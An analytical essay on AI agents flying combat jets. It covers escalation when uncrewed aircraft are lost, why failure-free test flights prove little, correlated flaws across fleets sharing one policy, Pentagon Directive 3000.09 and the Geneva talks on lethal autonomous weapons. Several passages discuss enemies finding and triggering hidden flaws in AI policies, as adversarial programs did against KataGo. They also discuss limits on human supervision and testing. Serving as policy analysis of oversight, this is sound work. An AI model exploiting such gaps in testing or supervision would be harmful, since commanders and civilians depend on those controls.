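Air forces can interrupt this chain at several points. They can restrict an agent to cautious flying in peacetime, or use a runtime assurance system to keep it well away from foreign aircraft whose positions the system can measure. Pilots can also hold their fire, as everyone did at Hainan and over the Black Sea. Horowitz, who writes mainly about nuclear weapons, says there is not yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on stability, and that leaders who understand the risks may become more careful about where they use AI.

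### When nobody dies

Losing an uncrewed jet may also give a government less reason to retaliate. The United States lost an expensive drone but no lives in the Black Sea collision, and it responded with protests and more surveillance flights. In June 2019, Iran shot down a larger US drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

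The RAND game supports the same conclusion. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Once the fighting killed people, Wong said, "It was a different game after that." A few incidents and one game are limited evidence, but they are consistent, and CNAS also thinks uncrewed systems could help keep a severe crisis stable.

Governments may be more willing to take risks when losing an aircraft doesn't mean losing a pilot. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between countries of similar strength, and any of these could grow into a larger war. An air force that considers its jets expendable would probably accept more incidents than one whose pilots are at risk. Nobody has measured how uncrewed aircraft affect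 the number of incidents or the chance that each one escalates, but if they tripled the first and halved the second, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

The restraint also depends on which aircraft has people in it. In the Hainan collision, the only person who died was the pilot of the fighter that was flying aggressively. If an agent had been flying it, China would have lost only an aircraft, and the 24 Americans on the EP-3 would have been in just as much danger.

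## Test standards and law: approving a weapon whose moves cannot be foreseen

An uncrewed jet can kill people in other aircraft and on the ground, so an air force has to decide how reliable the agent must be before the jet enters service. Test flights without a failure, the most obvious evidence of reliability, prove less than they seem to.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent has the same chance p of failing on every flight. It then completes n flights without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would be a one-in-20 stroke of luck:

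(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

DARPA's AI agents made 21 early test flights in the X-62A, and no safety pilot had to take over. For 21 flights, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the takeover rate is 13 percent, so an agent that needed a takeover on one flight in eight could still have produced that record.

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
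|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

In 2003, Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft at a rate of roughly one per 20,000 coalition sorties. Showing that an AI agent does no worse would take 60,000 flights without a failure. The X-62A flew about two dozen AI dogfight missions in eight months, and at that pace the test would take some 1,700 years. A hundred jets each flying twice a day could finish in ten months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 95,000 flights.

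Even the 13 percent bound is too low, because it treats the 21 flights as trials of one agent, when the developers changed nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software per flight. Counting only the final version's one flight raises the bound to 95 percent. The right figure is presumably between the two, since most of the software probably carried over from one flight to the next, but it is hard to say how much an old version's record should count as evidence about a new one.

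The calculation also assumes that later flights will resemble the tests. The pilots who flew against the X-62A obeyed training rules and were not trying to hurt anyone. If one combat flight in five involves a situation the tests never included, and the agent might fail in all of those, the bound rises from 13 to 31 percent.

Real enemies will also look for weak points. A flaw that shows up by chance in one fight out of 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of staying hidden through 21 flights. An enemy who knows about the flaw can try to trigger it in every fight, as the programs that beat KataGo did.

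A fair objection is that the bound ignores all evidence except the flights. Shield AI ran millions of simulated dogfights a day, and three million of them without a failure would put the bound at one in a million. But that figure is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. A simulator without structural limits would have counted turns that overload a real F-16 as safe. Flights are probably more useful for checking the simulator than for counting failures, because engineers can compare thousands of measurements from a single flight with the simulator's predictions. Engineers can learn little from either method about how the AI would perform against an enemy looking for a flaw in it.

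### Many aircraft, one policy

Aircraft that carry the same policy also carry the same flaws, so they can all fail at once. Suppose that an air force sends 20 uncrewed jets on a raid and that each has a 5 percent chance of failing. It loses one jet on average, however the failures are related. The chance of a disaster varies enormously:

| How failures are related | Lose at least half | Lose all 20 |
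|---|---|---|
| Each jet fails independently | 1 in 88 million | practically never |
| All 20 share one flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Two policies with unrelated flaws, ten jets each | 9.75% | 0.25% |

A real fleet would fall between the first two rows. Jets on the same raid are in different places and face different opponents, so a shared flaw would not always affect them all. But a frozen policy will keep repeating its mistakes, while a pilot who sees his wingman shot down can change how he flies within a minute.

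Human pilots also share flaws, because they learn from the same manuals. The Patriot missile crews of 2003 likewise all trusted their computer too much. Still, people's mistakes vary more than those of identical copies of a policy. A shared policy is easier to correct, though, because one update repairs every aircraft, while retraining an air force's pilots takes much longer.

Mixing policies makes total loss much less likely but raises the chance of losing half the force, as the last row shows. Anduril's FQ-44A can already switch between two companies' agents, but agents from different companies may still share flaws. Falco and the Lockheed Martin agent were built by separate teams, yet both learned to attack head-on in the same simulator.

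Shared flaws also make fleet testing slower than it looks. If the results of m flights have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth roughly

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent flights. Twenty identical jets that fly the same exercise with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two. The hundred jets that could complete 60,000 flights in ten months would therefore have to spread them over many different situations.

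### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense (DOD) sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the same was true of the previous version.

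The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, not by how the aircraft flies. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. DOD gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of such a group. A semi-autonomous weapon may also choose when to fire. An operator could therefore select four enemy fighters and let the agent decide which to attack first, whether to attack head-on and when to shoot, and the jet would still count as semi-autonomous.

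This definition would be hard to apply to a dogfight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. Fighters scatter within seconds at the merge, and other aircraft may join them.

The classification matters because the directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon that needs this review before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons that a human supervises, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles against other machines. An uncrewed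 jet that only returns fire might qualify, but its supervisor must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and a head-on pass would probably end too soon for the supervisor to intervene.

The testing rules apply to both classes. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Flights under peacetime training rules alone can't meet this standard, since they exclude the attacks an enemy would use and those the agent might use. Training a program solely to beat the agent would be a good way to meet the standard. The directive doesn't prescribe a method or a number of trials, but it requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". The negative-g turn in the Have Remy flights would be a natural subject for this analysis.

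Much of the directive is about preventing unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders did not mean to attack. The definition also covers civilian damage beyond what the law and the commander's orders allow. Falco's attack would not count as an unintended engagement, however strange it looked, if it was aimed at the right aircraft. A midair collision with a wingman may not count either, because it isn't clearly a use of force, though DOD's general system safety standard would cover it. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure, leaving minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering.

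Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, and Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. One fairly concrete consequence is that the weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. This makes sense for a drone circling over a battlefield, but an agent that stops mid-dogfight because its time is up may expose its tail to an enemy who has no such limit, and there may be no time to ask for instructions.

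### Retesting an agent that keeps changing

After a weapon's first operational tests, DOD requires any change to be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers should use simulation and other automated tools where they can. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved.

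It is hard to say what "substantially" means for a neural network. Retraining can alter every weight in a policy without changing a line of the program that runs it, so counting changed lines would miss the change. The new policy may fly much like the old one or quite differently. A better measure might be how often the two versions choose different commands in the same recorded situations, although two policies that agree 99.9 percent of the time could still differ in a situation where the wrong command kills someone.

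Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This requirement is sensible, but every correction restarts the count of failure-free flights. Suppose the hundred jets in the earlier example receive a new policy every month. Each version then flies about 6,000 times, so even a perfect record could not bring the upper bound on its failure rate below one in 2,000 flights. An air force therefore has to choose between frequent updates and long records, and it will probably choose frequent updates because its enemies will be adapting too.

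In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing.

The directive may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order in June. According to Just Security, a White House memorandum with a similar aim gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline has passed, apparently without a new text. The broader a new text's definition of autonomy, the more aircraft would go through senior review, whatever happened to the testing rules.

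The office that would check the tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has already shrunk. It approves the test plans for major weapons and judges whether the results are good enough. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The cut came at a bad time for AI combat pilots, because testing a learning agent against opponents that adapt takes more work than testing a missile, and each update adds to that work.

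### The rules under discussion in Geneva

Many countries are also legally required to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A country that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews before development and before entry into service.

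A lawyer can review an agent only if someone can say what it will do, and the agent may change every month after it passes, unlike a bomb. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would require a new review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or its anticipated effects. A new version of the agent that selects the same targets and only flies differently might not need one.

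The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The experts' December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Those responsible would limit the effects by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change the terms of its mission, for instance through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. A frozen policy like Falco's would comply with this rule.

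The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has gone further, calling since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* endorsed a later draft that combined the rule on effects with requirements that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The paper also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

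Much of the ICRC's concern is about cases unlike air combat. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. In a dogfight, users usually know roughly what the weapon will strike and where. The working paper treats missiles, tanks and warships as lower-risk targets because they are military by nature, unlike a civilian bus that carried soldiers yesterday. An enemy fighter plainly belongs in the same group. Its pilot is a person, but the agent would be targeting the aircraft. The difficult cases in the air are those in which the agent mistakes an airliner or a friendly jet for an enemy.

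In March 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to restore the wording on predictability to the draft. By the summer it was back, and Mexico's delegate welcomed it in a debate, according to a UN transcript. Stop Killer Robots also warned that realistic simulations can indicate how a system will behave only if it is simpler and deterministic. That is too pessimistic about agents in general, since Falco's developers could have learned a good deal about its habits from simulated fights. But the Go experiments support the warning where an opponent is looking for mistakes.

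The experts adopted their final report on September 4. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, summarized it the following week at a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, but not predictable functioning. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide how to control its own weapons.

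In another respect, the experts went further than the Pentagon. In den Bosch told a UN session that their definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for, whereas Directive 3000.09 relies on intended use. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, although its operators reportedly approve each target. The Pentagon could class a jet operated this way as semi-autonomous, while the Geneva definition might well include it.

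On November 21, 2026, the treaty's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Any single party can block the result, so a strict rule on predictability is unlikely to remain in the final text unless those three governments come to support it.

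### Must a commander foresee the maneuver?

The December draft is about effects and does not mention maneuvers. In the UN session, Turkey's delegate interpreted the later text to mean that control need not be constant and that a weapon may act autonomously within a mission that a human has authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". Those two functions make up nearly all of a dogfight.

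This reading fits how commanders already work. A commander doesn't know in advance which way a human pilot will turn at the merge or what path a homing missile will take, but he knows what he has sent them to attack and roughly where. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the related point that a system may perform its task reliably and still be unpredictable in its individual actions, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will encounter.

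A requirement to foresee each move would also make the agent easier to shoot down, because it could no longer randomize its turns as a good defender should. A commander who knows that the agent turns left on a third of passes can estimate its losses without knowing what it will do on the next pass.

But maneuvers can change the effects. At 850 feet per second, a jet could end a five-minute fight 42 nautical miles from where it began, possibly across a border. If an aircraft were hit at 20,000 feet while flying level at that speed, its debris would take 35 seconds to fall and land about five nautical miles farther on, ignoring air resistance. A commander who wants to keep debris off a city has to keep the whole fight at least that far away, and farther to be safe, since a damaged aircraft may glide. The commander needs to know where the fight can go, and a geofence can enforce that limit.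 The agent can be left to choose the turns inside it.

The agent's behavior after a hit is harder to constrain. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Falco's simulated fights ended at the kill, so they would not have taught it to leave a parachuting pilot alone. A tester would have to check this separately, and a commander who knew only that the agent nearly always wins would not know how it behaves after a kill.

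The effects test therefore seems right as a rule for commanders, provided somebody has limited the maneuvers that could harm others. It is less useful to the wingman, who has to avoid the jet and so needs to know its next move. It also leaves the problem of opacity, because if nobody knows why an agent made its choices in testing, they have little basis for predicting the effects of its choices in situations the tests did not include.

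### Approving an agent the way air forces approve pilots

Heron's Ben Bell holds that a frightening tactic can still be effective, which suggests judging agents by their results. Air forces already judge human pilots this way. An examiner flies with a pilot, watches what he does and signs the form, without inspecting how he reaches his decisions. Human pilots are not especially predictable either. They caused the collisions off Hainan and over the Black Sea, and one may have shot down the F-16 lost near Iran. If an agent can show a lower rate of such accidents under similar conditions, refusing to use it because its turns look odd would lead to more deaths.

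This is a strong argument, but an examiner learns much more from a few good flights about a pilot than about an agent. Before takeoff, he can already assume that the pilot is afraid of hitting the ground, knows that his wingman is a friend and would notice an airliner. An agent's good flying does not justify these assumptions. The Go program KataGo, for example, played at a superhuman level but still gave away two stones for nothing.

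Responsibility is harder to settle. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. DOD expects everyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care. But if a commander uses an approved agent exactly as instructed and a hidden flaw makes it shoot down a friendly jet, it would be unfair to punish him for a flaw he could not have known about. The officials who approved the agent may have had only test results to go on, and they could fairly say that those results were good. If a human pilot had shot down the jet, investigators could question him and a court could try him.

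Performance testing can answer part of this objection if commanders receive the results. The draft calls for everyone in the chain of command to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. With Patriot, Army tests had shown that the computer misclassified aircraft, but nobody taught the crews about it. The approval document for an agent could state the exact version tested, the conditions in which testers flew it and every failure they found. A commander who ignored that document would be responsible in the ordinary way.

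Correlated failure is a reason to make the examination stricter. Suppose every candidate who passes, human or machine, has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw that the examiners missed. An air force that qualifies 500 pilots can expect about five to have such a flaw, scattered across its squadrons. If it puts one approved policy into 500 jets, there is a 99 percent chance that no jet has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that they all do.

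Fielding the jets gradually would help expose some flaws before the whole fleet is flying. If a flaw appears by chance on one flight in 1,000, a first group of 20 jets, each flying twice a day, would run into it about once every 25 days. But a flaw that only an enemy would provoke might not appear at all in peacetime, and an enemy who has found one has good reason to keep it secret until a war starts.
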